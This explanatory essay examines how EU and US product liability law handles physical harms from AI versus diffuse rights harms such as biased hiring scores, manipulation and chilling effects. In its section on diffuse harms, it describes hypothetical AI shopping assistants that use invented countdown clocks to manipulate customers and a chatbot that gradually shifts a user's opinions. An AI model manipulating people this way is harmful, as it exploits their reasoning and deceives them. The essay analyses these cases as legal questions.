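# Why product liability fits physical harms from AI but struggles with diffuse harms to rights

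## What product liability requires, and what makes a harm diffuse

Product liability law makes the maker of a defective product compensate the people its defect has injured. It took its modern form in the twentieth century, when mass-produced cars, drugs and household goods began to hurt people who had never dealt with the manufacturer. Courts and legislatures in Europe and the United States are now working out how far it applies to software and artificial intelligence. Product liability operates through private lawsuits, in which someone who has been harmed sues and receives money if the claim succeeds.

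In one invented case, a delivery robot fails to detect a woman stepping off the kerb, hits her and breaks her leg. In another, an employer uses a tool that scores job applicants out of 100, and rejects everyone who scores under 70. The tool's developers trained it on old hiring records that favoured the young, so it takes about two points off each of ten thousand older applicants. Nobody tells them about the deduction, and most would have got the same result without it.

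To win against the robot's maker, the pedestrian has to show four things: a product, a defect in it, damage of a kind the law recognises, and a causal link between the defect and the damage. An applicant who brought a product liability claim against the maker of the hiring tool would face the same list. (Discrimination law may give the applicant a separate claim, on different terms and often against the employer.)

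### The product and the damage

The robot is a product by any definition, and it does not matter that the pedestrian never bought it. In the nineteenth century it would have mattered, because courts allowed claims only from people who had a contract with the seller. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the change to the arrival of the car. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a New York court allowed an injured driver to sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it, and the same reasoning allowed a claim by a pedestrian hit by the car.

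Software is harder to classify. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026 and lists software among them. It does not cover services as such, so applying it to software requires a line between products and services. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper from an independent non-profit that researches European law, tentatively draws that line according to who is really using the software. A person who drives their own car uses a product, while a taxi passenger receives a service. When a hospital runs a cancer-detection system on a patient, the system is its developer's product, but the hospital's reading of the result is a service. By the same reasoning,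 the hiring tool would be a product in a claim against its maker, even though the employer runs it. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the distinction.

American courts have traditionally looked for something tangible when deciding what counts as a product, and they have split over social media platforms and their algorithms. Sharkey, who teaches law at New York University, would have them consider mass production and the scale of the risk. Off-the-shelf software would then be a product, while tailor-made software would be closer to a service. A tool for sifting job applicants would count if hundreds of employers bought the same version, but might not if a vendor built it around one firm's records.

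The two cases differ in whether the law recognises the harm as damage. A broken leg clearly qualifies. The European directive limits compensation to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and to some damage to property and data. American claims typically concern physical injury or damage to property. A missed interview, and any salary that might have followed, fall into none of these categories.

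### Defect, with or without carelessness

Someone who sues in negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The evidence, such as test results, design notes and internal warnings, is usually in the defendant's own files. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove that the product was defective but doesn't have to prove a lack of care, and the maker cannot avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care.

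Roger Traynor, a judge on California's Supreme Court, argued for strict liability for defective products in a 1944 case against a Coca-Cola bottler, reasoning that manufacturers can foresee hazards and deal with them better than their customers can. He persuaded his court to adopt the rule in 1963. Two years later the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an unofficial but influential summary of American law, included it, and almost every state followed within a few years.

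Strict liability in this sense requires a defect in the product, so a maker isn't liable for every injury its product contributes to. When a bottle leaves the plant with a hairline crack and bursts, a court can see that it departs from the intended design, which lawyers call a manufacturing defect. Software faults are seldom of this kind, because every copy has the same fault. The plaintiff will instead claim that the design itself was unsafe, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger users could not see. In a design defect case, the court has no sound copy to compare the product with, and American courts use two rival tests.

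Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it was "more dangerous than would be contemplated by the ordinary user". That wording comes from a Nevada ruling against Ford, reproduced in CALI's law-school teaching text *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*. Ford had argued that consumers have no expectations about the strength-to-weight ratio of a car roof. The court answered that jurors could listen to experts and then decide whether the roof gave less protection than a reasonable consumer would expect. An AI company could make Ford's argument about the internals of its model, and a Nevada court would presumably give the same answer.

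The risk-utility test has the court weigh the dangers of a design against its benefits. Its stricter form also requires the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning another way of building the product that would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) surveyed all fifty states and Washington, D.C., and found that seven states keep the classic consumer expectations test, while sixteen jurisdictions require risk-utility plus an alternative design. New Hampshire uses risk-utility without requiring an alternative design, and three more states have standards that amount to risk-utility in practice. Most of the others combine the two tests in some way. Several let claimants choose, and California and three others reserve consumer expectations for cases simple enough for jurors to decide without experts. Clune wants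 every state to keep the consumer test available and so is not neutral on its merits, but the drafters of the alternative-design rule also admitted one of the survey's points, that the rule moves back towards negligence. Much of the United States therefore applies a standard to designs that is closer to negligence than the term "strict liability" suggests.

The choice of test affects the cost of the pedestrian's case more than her chance of winning. Anyone can judge whether a pavement robot should run into people. If she has to offer an alternative design, her experts must show that, for example, a second sensor or a lower speed near kerbs would have prevented the collision without making the robot useless or prohibitively expensive.

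The European test resembles the consumer expectations test, but it measures what the public at large may expect, regardless of what the particular claimant expected. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of all the circumstances, including the needs of the group for whom the maker intended the product (children, for instance) and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The European Law Institute reports that lawyers dispute whether a judge may also weigh risks against benefits, and that only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

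The institute also stresses that the European test concerns safety, not usefulness, with one narrow exception for products whose purpose is to prevent damage. This creates a problem for the rejected applicant that is separate from the kind of damage, because a tool that ranks candidates badly or unfairly may be poor, or even unlawful to use, without threatening anyone's body, property or data.

### Causation and the standard of proof

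Lawyers usually test factual causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defect. A but-for cause must be necessary for the outcome but need not be sufficient, so every outcome has a great many of them. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016) gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child. Twenty years later the child, now a pilot, crashes a small plane and injures a passenger. The couple's decision is a factual cause of the passenger's injuries, but nobody would hold them liable, because the law also limits which consequences a defendant must answer for. American lawyers call this limit proximate cause. European countries have their own versions, expressed as foreseeability, directness or the "adequacy" of the cause.

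In American civil cases, the claimant must prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the defect more likely than not caused the harm. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which applies in criminal cases. The new directive also requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, with some presumptions that the maker can rebut. Each member state sets its own standard of proof, so the same evidence could succeed in one country and fail in another.

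All this is almost a formality for the broken leg. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), a draft of a later summary of American law, uses a similar example, a passenger who breaks a limb in a car crash. Everyone knows that a crash can break a bone, the injury follows at once, and other explanations are easy to rule out.

Causation is harder to prove for disease, and courts in cases about drugs and toxic substances now divide the question in two. General causation is whether a product can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused this claimant's harm. Studies that compare exposed and unexposed groups can establish general causation, but they cannot show which exposed people fell ill because of the exposure and which would have fallen ill anyway. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues note in *Differential Etiology* that scientists study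 the effects of causes in groups, while a court must decide what caused one individual's harm.

The hiring tool has the same structure. Suppose that 4,000 of the ten thousand older applicants would have reached 70 without the deduction, and that 3,700 do with it. General causation is then beyond dispute, because the tool denied 300 people an interview. But 6,300 people were rejected, and a claimant about whom the court knows nothing else has roughly a one in twenty chance of being among the 300, which is far short of more likely than not. Re-running the scores without the deduction would identify the 300, since they are the people who would have scored 70 or 71. But a claimant would need both the vendor's and the employer's records to do this, and would first need a reason to suspect that something was wrong.

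### Two kinds of risk, with a blurred edge

Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law at the University of Vienna who co-wrote the European Law Institute's paper, divides the risks of AI into two kinds that roughly match the two cases. Physical safety risks are death, personal injury and damage to property. She adds damage to data and to the working of other digital systems, because she thinks wiping a customer database in the cloud should count the same as smashing the hard disk that held it. Fundamental rights risks include discrimination, exploitation, manipulation, humiliation and oppression. They are mainly non-economic and do not arise merely as a consequence of physical harm. She also counts collective risks as rights risks, such as those to democracy, the rule of law and freedom of expression in general. Lawmakers have traditionally dealt with rights risks through special regimes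 like data protection and anti-discrimination law.

Wendehorst warns against overstating the division between safety harms and rights harms, and two of her grey zones are important for AI. One is psychological harm. She treats it as a traditional safety harm if a chatbot leaves a user with depression that meets the World Health Organization's diagnostic criteria, and as a rights harm if the user is stressed or anxious but not ill. She concedes that the line is not always easy to draw. The same exchanges with a chatbot could cause a safety harm to one user and a rights harm to another.

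The other grey zone is pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or property damage. Wendehorst's example is an AI system that manipulates consumers into buying overpriced goods. Most legal systems do not compensate such losses outside a contract unless there is a further element, such as fraud or other illegal conduct. Where the law does recognise them, she thinks they are closer to rights risks. The applicants' case also involves both kinds of harm, because discrimination in recruitment is primarily a harm to rights but also costs the people it affects money.

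### Three diffuse harms

A diffuse rights harm is an interference with people's rights that is spread over so many people or decisions that the harm to each person, or from each decision, is small or hard to trace. Other harms to rights can be as easy to trace as a physical injury. If someone uses an image generator to make a humiliating fake of a named woman, there is one victim, one image and a date. Three diffuse harms come up repeatedly in arguments about AI.

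Manipulation means influencing people's choices by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. A shopping assistant is persuading a customer if it truthfully says that a cheaper product breaks more often, but it is manipulating customers if it has been tuned for sales and shows invented countdown clocks to those most likely to panic. Plenty of ordinary advertising falls between the two, which makes the boundary hard to state as a legal rule.

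A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or inquiry because they fear the consequences. Employees who believe that software reads their messages may stop discussing pay or a union, whether or not the software would have flagged them. The harm consists of speech and inquiry that did not happen, so it leaves very little evidence.

Cumulative discrimination is the disadvantage a group accumulates over many decisions, each of which may look minor or defensible. The two lost points are one instance. If the tools that landlords, lenders and insurers use apply a similar small penalty, the same people are penalized repeatedly, and no single decision accounts for their overall disadvantage.

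These harms can be diffuse in four ways, and a harm may be diffuse in one way and concentrated in the others. It can be spread over many people, as when ten thousand applicants lose two points each and hardly any of them has enough at stake to hire a lawyer. It can also be spread over time, as when a companion chatbot shifts a user's opinions over a year of conversations without injuring the user on any particular day. That makes it hard to apply a rule like the directive's three-year limit for starting a claim, which runs from when the person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

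A harm can be diffuse because it has many causes. An applicant's rejection can depend on the hiring tool, the employer's choice of pass mark, the records behind the training data, the strength of the other candidates, and often a recruiter who could have overruled the score. A harm can also lack an individual victim. If automated accounts make a public debate less honest, everyone in the country is slightly worse off, including people who never read any of it, but nobody has an individual injury to bring to court.

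A harm is not diffuse in this sense merely because it affects many people. If a fault led a fleet of robots to break a thousand people's legs, each claimant would have an X-ray and a date of injury. Uncertainty about the cause does not rule out a product liability claim either. Product liability has dealt for decades with cancers that may have come from a drug, a workplace or no identifiable source. Each claimant in those cases at least has a diagnosed illness on which to base a claim.

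## The case for keeping product liability to bodily injury, property and data

One answer to diffuse harms is to keep them out of product liability. People who take this view think strict liability is tolerable because it covers only injuries that courts can recognise and measure. They can still accept that discrimination and manipulation are harmful and sometimes warrant compensation, but they think other laws, with their own tests of wrongdoing, should deal with such harms. The European Union has just legislated on this basis.

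### Wide on products, narrow on damage

The European Union's new directive, which replaces one from 1985, defines products broadly. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, class AI systems as software and the companies that develop them as manufacturers. Software counts as a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. A digital service that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as part of the product if the manufacturer controls it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer. The main exemption for software covers free and open-source programs developed or supplied outside any commercial activity.

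Article 6 of the directive grants compensation "in respect of only the following types of damage": death or personal injury; damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything the owner uses exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. A leak of personal data doesn't qualify because the data is still intact, and the directive leaves leaks to data protection law.

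According to the recitals, psychological harm counts as personal injury only if a doctor can certify it, it affects the person's general state of health, and it is serious enough that it could require treatment. The European Law Institute warns that this may be narrower than the ordinary concept of damage in some countries. It also says the list excludes lost opportunities in life, which fairly describes what the rejected job applicants suffered.

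Article 6 determines which harms can start a claim, but a claimant who has suffered one of those harms can recover a wider range of losses. The pedestrian with the broken leg can recover her medical bills and lost wages, and compensation for pain if her country's law allows it. The applicant cannot recover lost wages, because they did not result from an injury or from damage to property or data.

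Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability under this Directive". The words "by themselves" leave some room for a claim by someone who became clinically depressed because of discrimination, although she would still have to prove that the product was unsafe. Member states cannot add discrimination to the harms the directive covers, because it forbids national product liability rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. They can still compensate victims of discrimination under other laws, such as negligence, contract or data protection.

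The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022), published with the original proposal, discusses someone who fails a job interview because of discriminatory AI recruitment software. The Commission answered that the new rules would not compensate that person. The AI Act, then still a draft, was supposed to prevent such cases. Where it failed, victims could turn to national liability rules, with some help from a proposed AI Liability Directive. The Commission has since withdrawn that proposal, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

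The directive treats lost money the same way. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses an agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if a defect in the agent injures somebody, but not if the agent only loses money.

### How far the directive has become law

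A directive takes effect through national legislation, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly visible progress.

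Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software maker's account of the new rules. At least four states have therefore finished, and Slovakia and the Netherlands may have too, because both were on course to do so in the autumn. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, but the national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

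National versions also differ in some details, including what counts as damage. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues point out in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026) that the Dutch draft does not expressly require psychological harm to be medically recognized. If that wording survives, someone will probably ask a Dutch court to compensate ordinary distress, and the court will have to decide whether the directive permits it.

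### Safety from what?

The first argument for keeping the list of damage short comes from the meaning of defect. Under the European test, a product is defective if it is not safe enough, so the test depends on which harms the product should be safe from. In the European Law Institute's analysis, the list of damage identifies those harms, and a defect is a characteristic of the product that threatens people, property or the integrity of data. The institute argues that also holding makers liable when their products work badly would allow claims for pure economic loss.

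If a legislature added discrimination to Article 6 and changed nothing else, a court hearing the older applicants' claim could treat discrimination as compensable damage, but it would have no way to tell whether the hiring tool was defective. It might require the tool to select the same share of older and younger applicants, or require its mistakes to fall equally on both groups. A tool that meets one of these standards will often fail the other, so the court would have to choose between them, which it would not have to do to decide that a delivery robot should stop for pedestrians.

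Manipulation and chilling effects fit the test even less well. A shopping assistant that manipulates its users may be doing what its maker designed it to do, and software that reads employees' messages can frighten them into silence without malfunctioning. The argument therefore applies to all three diffuse harms under current law.

It is a weaker argument against changing the law, since legislators can rewrite both provisions. They made similar changes in the new directive, which added data loss to the list of damage and cybersecurity to the factors a court considers when deciding whether a product is defective. Article 7 also offers a model for going further, because it treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. A legislature could say that a hiring tool is defective if it breaks a rule designed to protect applicants from discrimination. The AI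 Act already has rules of this kind, including a duty to examine the training data of recruitment systems for bias.

A defender of the directive can answer that this would be product liability in name only, because the maker would be paying for breaking a rule. That is a good answer for manipulation and chilling effects, where somebody would first have to write the rule and settle its limits. It is less convincing for discrimination, because legislatures and courts have spent decades working out what is unlawful.

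### Losses that nobody has a duty to prevent

American law draws a similar boundary with the economic loss rule, which bars most claims in negligence or strict liability for pure economic loss. Roger Traynor, the judge who had brought strict product liability to California, set one of its limits in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965). A haulier whose new truck bounced violently sued to recover his money and his lost profits. He won because the manufacturer had given him a written warranty. Traynor wrote that strict liability would not have covered these losses, because a manufacturer should be liable for how well its product performs in a customer's business only if it has agreed to be.

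The US Supreme Court took the same position in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ships' turbines that broke down and damaged only themselves. The court said that if product liability covered such losses, "contract law would drown in a sea of tort". The directive similarly excludes damage to the defective product itself.

That reasoning works for buyers, who can ask for a warranty or pay less, but it does not explain why strangers should go uncompensated. For strangers, courts rely on the difficulty of deciding where liability should end. Starting in late 2015, a leak at a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court refused in 2019 to let those businesses sue in negligence for lost income alone. Their suppliers and employees had lost money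 too, and the court saw no principled way to decide who could claim.

Both lines of cases rest on the idea that people are allowed to cause each other losses. A new bakery takes customers from the old one, and an employer who fills a post disappoints everybody else who applied. In its 2020 restatement of the law on economic harm, the American Law Institute therefore recognised no general duty to avoid unintentionally causing others economic loss. Distress without physical injury is also hard to claim for in negligence, although the rules are different and vary from state to state. If every disappointing outcome were compensable, the hiring tool's 6,300 rejections could lead to 6,300 lawsuits, most from people whom a perfectly fair tool would also have rejected.

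The older applicants, however, are complaining that the tool took two points off their scores because of their age, not that they were disappointed. Discrimination law already makes some such treatment unlawful. A defendant who owes no general duty can still be liable for breaching a specific one, and the economic loss rule does not cancel rights that a statute creates. The argument therefore shows at most that claims of cumulative discrimination belong in discrimination law. It does not settle whether the tool's maker, as well as the employer, should be liable to the applicants.

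The argument partly works for manipulation. Fake countdown clocks may amount to fraud or an unfair commercial practice, both of which the law has long treated as wrongs. But if an assistant orders true information in a way that slightly favours its owner's products, it is much harder to say what duty has been broken.

The argument is strongest for chilling effects. People keep quiet because they fear how their neighbours, customers and relatives will react, and nobody has a general duty to prevent this. One exception is American labour law, which protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay or a union, so an employer that spies on those discussions may be acting unlawfully. A public agency enforces that rule, and the employees normally cannot sue for damages under it.

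American law may eventually have a more specific answer for AI. The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, and its advisers discussed a second preliminary draft in June 2026, according to the European Law Institute. The draft covers the line between products and services, among other topics. Preliminary drafts do not commit the institute, and it has not yet taken an official position on which kinds of damage an AI developer should pay for.

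### What insurers can price

Liability insurance turns an unpredictable loss into a known annual cost. A small company that could not buy it might reasonably decide not to sell its product. To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often claims will arise and how large they will be, and needs some confidence that they will not all arrive at once.

Bodily injury is well suited to insurance because insurers have decades of medical bills, wage records and court awards to work from. The directive also limits how long they are exposed, since a claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. It does not cap the amount. The old rules set a minimum for property claims and allowed a cap on a producer's total liability, but the European Commission proposed abolishing both so that victims could recover their losses in full. Without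 that cap, limiting a producer's liability depends more on which types of damage the directive covers.

An insurer asked to cover manipulation would have far less to go on. Suppose a bad update made a shopping assistant manipulative, and a court decided that each of its fifty million users had suffered €20 worth of harm. The maker would owe a billion euros. Another court might put the harm at €2 or €200 per user, because there is no established price for a slightly worse decision. The insurer also could not count on only a few users being harmed, since all fifty million used the same model. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo raised a similar concern in a 1931 case about negligent accountants, warning that they could face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

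But insurers already cover several harms that are neither physical nor easy to measure. American employers can buy policies that pay for discrimination claims, and standard business policies usually cover libel and some invasions of privacy. These harms became insurable after legislatures and courts had defined them and produced a record of claims, which suggests that newer harms are hard to insure partly because they are new. A legislature could make them insurable sooner by fixing damages per person or capping the total.

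Insurers worry about physical harms from AI as well as harms to rights. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and the broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage too. If people could claim only for harms that were easy to insure, they would be unable to claim for some physical injuries from AI.

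The insurance argument therefore shows more clearly that liability needs definite limits than where those limits should be. It is persuasive for manipulation and chilling effects, which have no agreed unit of loss and little claims history. It is weak for discrimination, although a biased tool that hundreds of employers use could still produce more claims at once than an insurer had planned for.

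### Damages that silence speech

The last argument is that holding companies liable for their software's output would lead them to suppress useful and lawful speech. Its classic source is the US Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. An advertisement placed in the newspaper by supporters of the civil rights movement had criticised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, and got some minor facts wrong. The city commissioner who supervised the police sued for libel, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public official can win damages for a false statement about his official conduct only if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The court reasoned that under a stricter rule, critics would hold back even true statements because they might be unable to prove them or afford the trial.

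An AI company has even more reason to be cautious than a newspaper. It gains almost nothing from any single good answer, but one bad answer could bring a lawsuit, so the easiest precaution is often to have the system refuse to answer. If the company owed damages whenever a chatbot influenced somebody improperly, it might stop the chatbot from discussing elections, medicine or religion at all. In 2024, Google restricted its Gemini chatbot's answers about elections even though it faced no such liability.

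Users would bear much of that burden. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the US Constitution should protect what AI systems generate. They base this partly on the companies' rights, but more on the rights of users, who have an interest in receiving information and in using these systems to express themselves.

However, this argument does not support drawing the line at bodily injury. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became so ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms that they needed liver transplants. An American appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, partly because such liability would inhibit people from sharing ideas. The plaintiffs' injuries were physical, but they lost because the alleged defect was in what the book said.

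European law has a similar exception. The directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, and the EU's Court of Justice had already refused to apply product liability to harmful health advice in a newspaper. The European Law Institute has considered how this applies to AI, using the example of a home remedy for a skin disease that should be left on for eight minutes. If a platform's AI system displays a user's post that says eight hours by mistake, and a reader's skin is burnt, the institute would give the platform the same protection as a newspaper. If the system writes the faulty recipe itself, the platform, as the system's manufacturer, is liable for the same injury. The institute would also hold the platform liable for that injury if the system had learned to pick out the longest treatment times and so passed over posts with the correct one.

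*Sullivan* required more fault from the speaker but did not abolish libel claims. That is a reason to be wary of *strict* liability for speech, but it leaves room for claims against companies that know their systems are spreading falsehoods. Volokh himself does not think AI companies should be immune. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), he argues that a company could be liable for defamation if, for example, a victim told it about a false accusation and the company let its system keep repeating the accusation.

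Among the diffuse harms, this argument applies only to manipulation, where the claim is about what the system said and how it influenced someone. A hiring score is part of a decision, and American courts have long let governments forbid discriminatory decisions even when they are carried out through words. The Supreme Court observed in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". Concern for free speech can favour the claimant in cases about chilling effects. If employees have stopped talking about a union because software reads their messages, damages would penalise the monitoring and might leave employees freer to speak.

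## The case for making AI companies pay for harms to rights

Under the new European product liability directive, a company may have to pay if its app deletes somebody's holiday photographs, but not if its hiring tool makes somebody lose a career. People who want liability to cover harms to rights object that the directive leaves out the harms AI is most likely to add.

### What AI adds, and who bears the cost

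Wendehorst argues that harms to rights are much more specific to AI than physical harms are. A delivery robot injures people in much the same way as a van does, and courts have dealt with vans for a century. But a prejudiced recruiter can reject only the people whose applications reach him, whereas a biased hiring tool takes the same two points off every older applicant at every firm that buys it. Yet when Wendehorst surveyed the forms of liability used across Europe, she found that most concentrate on death, injury and property damage. She, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues told the European Commission in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation* that lawyers debating AI liability usually did not discuss discrimination, manipulation or exploitation. Sandra Wachter (2024), a professor at Oxford, makes a similar complaint about the liability proposals the Commission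 later published.

Employers discriminated in hiring long before they had software, so AI has changed the scale of this harm more than its nature. The larger scale also changes who can prevent it, because a vendor can correct a biased tool for every employer that uses it, whereas thousands of biased recruiters would each have to change their behavior. Economists who study liability generally want it to fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, which here is often the vendor.

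They also expect a company to take too little care if others bear the cost of its mistakes. Suppose retraining the hiring tool would cost €200,000, and each of the 300 interviews it wrongly denies is worth €2,000 to the applicant. Without retraining, the applicants lose €600,000 so that the vendor can save €200,000. The vendor has little financial reason to retrain the tool if it never pays damages, but if it expects to pay for all 300 interviews, it would save €400,000 by retraining.

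The vendor might retrain the tool anyway, to protect its reputation or to keep customers who are worried about discrimination claims, but these motives are weak if nobody knows about the deduction. Liability also gives the vendor less reason to act in that case, because fewer people will sue. If only one in ten of the 300 sued and won, the vendor would pay €60,000 and still be better off leaving the tool as it is. The case for compensation therefore depends on how many people would claim, as well as on what they would be legally owed.

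### Wendehorst's proposals

Wendehorst made her proposals while the AI Act was still a draft, and she hoped it would supply the standards that liability law lacks. Her most ambitious proposal would extend product liability to products that lack "fundamental rights safety", so a tool could be defective because it endangered people's rights. Legislators can simply require products to be safe because a large body of safety law already gives that word a meaning. No such body of law exists for rights, so she looks for a substitute in the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools.

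She sorts those duties into two groups. The first requires the system to be accurate, robust, secure, understandable to its users and open to human oversight. The second requires good working practices, such as managing risks, checking training data and keeping records. If a tool fell short on accuracy or robustness and this harmed someone, the tool would be defective and its provider could be liable. Her example is recruitment software with a strong bias against women.

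Bad working habits would affect the burden of proof but would not count as a defect, because a developer can keep poor records and still produce a fair tool. If the training data did not comply with the rules, the court would presume that the tool was defective. If the logs were missing, the court would presume that they would have counted against the provider.

This would give courts something to measure, but it might not catch the two-point deduction, because a tool can be accurate overall and still be wrong about one group. If the vendor promised scores accurate to within five points, the older applicants would have to argue that a tool is inaccurate whenever its errors all run against the same people. The scheme would do even less about manipulation, since a shopping assistant may manipulate customers best when its predictions about them are most accurate. Wendehorst herself says the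 draft Act did not spell out what its requirements were supposed to achieve or prevent, and that designing such a scheme would be challenging.

She proposes vicarious liability for the business that uses the tool, which would make it answer for the tool's mistakes much as employers often must answer for their staff's wrongs. If a bank clerk miscalculates a customer's credit score, the clerk, the bank or both will usually be liable. If software makes the same mistake, the bank may escape liability by showing that it bought the software from a recognised supplier and monitored it properly. The customer may then be unable to prove that the software was defective, and product liability would not cover the loss anyway.

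Wendehorst proposes that the law treat AI that does a person's job as it would treat the person. In the modest version, a business would be liable for its software's mistakes to the same extent that national law makes it liable for an employee's. If no human could do the task, courts would compare the software with similar technology on the market. In a bolder version, EU law would make a business liable whenever its staff or its AI fell below the standard that people can reasonably expect of the business, whatever the reason.

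Vicarious liability is probably the most useful of the proposals for a rejected applicant, because she would not have to find out how the tool failed. She would only have to show that the employer had assessed her improperly or discriminated against her. But the employer would be paying for a fault that only the vendor can fix, unless their contract let the employer recover the money. In *Mobley v. Workday*, American applicants are trying to hold a vendor directly liable by arguing that it acted as the employers' agent. Vicarious liability also has no effect where a human would not have been liable for doing the same thing. For example, a salesman can legally flatter a customer into buying an expensive coat, so a shop would not be liable if its software did so.

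Non-compliance liability, which means paying damages for harm caused by breaking a specific rule, could cover more cases of manipulation. It already exists in European data protection and discrimination law. Wendehorst would extend it to the AI Act, especially to the practices the Act bans. The final Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause them significant harm or are likely to do so, but it gives victims no right to damages.

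Adding such a right would be fairly simple, but the ban is narrow, and someone who has only overpaid for a kettle would struggle to show significant harm. Wendehorst complained that the draft picked out isolated practices, and she wanted a fuller list with a general clause for unforeseen cases. The main attraction of tying liability to a rule is that companies know in advance what they have to avoid. A general clause would catch more manipulation but make that harder to know.

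### When a person approves the decision

Suppose the employer stops rejecting people automatically, and a recruiter now looks at each score and clicks a button to confirm the rejection. The two points are still missing, but both the employer and the vendor can say that a human made the decision.

The legal scholar Botero Arcila explains in *AI Liability in Europe* that people who supervise software often defer to it, especially when they are short of time or the task is complex. Others stop trusting it after seeing it make a mistake, and then ignore good advice. One of her examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a system that tended to mark parents with dual nationality as high-risk. Officials reviewed the cases, but the system did not show them why it had marked a parent, and parents struggled to find out what they had supposedly got wrong. The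 authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, and the bias did not come to light until 2019.

Botero Arcila cites American research in which child-welfare workers corrected faulty risk scores because they could also see the records behind them. Whether a reviewer protects anybody seems to depend on what she can see, how much time she has and whether her employer will let her disagree with the software. A liability rule based only on whether a human took part ignores these conditions and gives companies a reason to add a reviewer just for appearances.

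### Attempts to legislate in Europe

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) asked the Commission to propose a law and supplied a draft. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable for death, injury and property damage, and for "significant immaterial harm that results in a verifiable economic loss". Operators would have needed insurance, and their only defence would have been force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event beyond their control. The draft's list of high-risk systems was still blank when Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25.

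Wendehorst thought the draft went much too far because it made liability depend only on whether the AI had caused the harm. If a tool correctly advised an employer to turn down a weak candidate, and she lost money as a result, the employer would owe her full compensation even though nobody had treated her unfairly. Wendehorst's objection is convincing, and each of her own proposals includes some test of wrongdoing.

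The draft would also have provided less compensation than it appeared to. It capped compensation for immaterial harm at €1 million, to be shared among everyone harmed by the same operation of a system. If a court treated one round of scoring as a single operation, the 300 applicants who lost interviews would have received at most about €3,300 each. Employees who had stopped talking about a union would usually have received nothing, because silence rarely causes a verifiable economic loss.

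Two years later, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was more cautious. It left national law to decide which harms deserved compensation, kept the requirement of fault, and tried to make evidence easier to obtain. A claimant with a plausible case could ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. Once the claimant had established fault, the court would also presume that the fault had led to the AI's output, if this was reasonably likely. The company could rebut either presumption.

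An older applicant could have used these rules to obtain the vendor's training records if she already had some reason to suspect the tool. If the training data broke the AI Act's rules, that would have established the vendor's fault, and the court would have presumed that the bad data had lowered her score. But the presumption of causality covered only what happened inside the software, so she would still have had to prove the hardest part, that the lower score was why she didn't get an interview. Disclosure of the scoring records might have helped her more than the presumption.

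She would probably have lost all this help if a recruiter had approved the rejection. A recital excluded harm that resulted from a person's assessment when the AI had only advised them, on the grounds that such harm was no harder to trace than any other. But the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Botero Arcila therefore feared that the exclusion would apply to many of the systems most likely to affect rights, including the kind behind the Dutch scandal.

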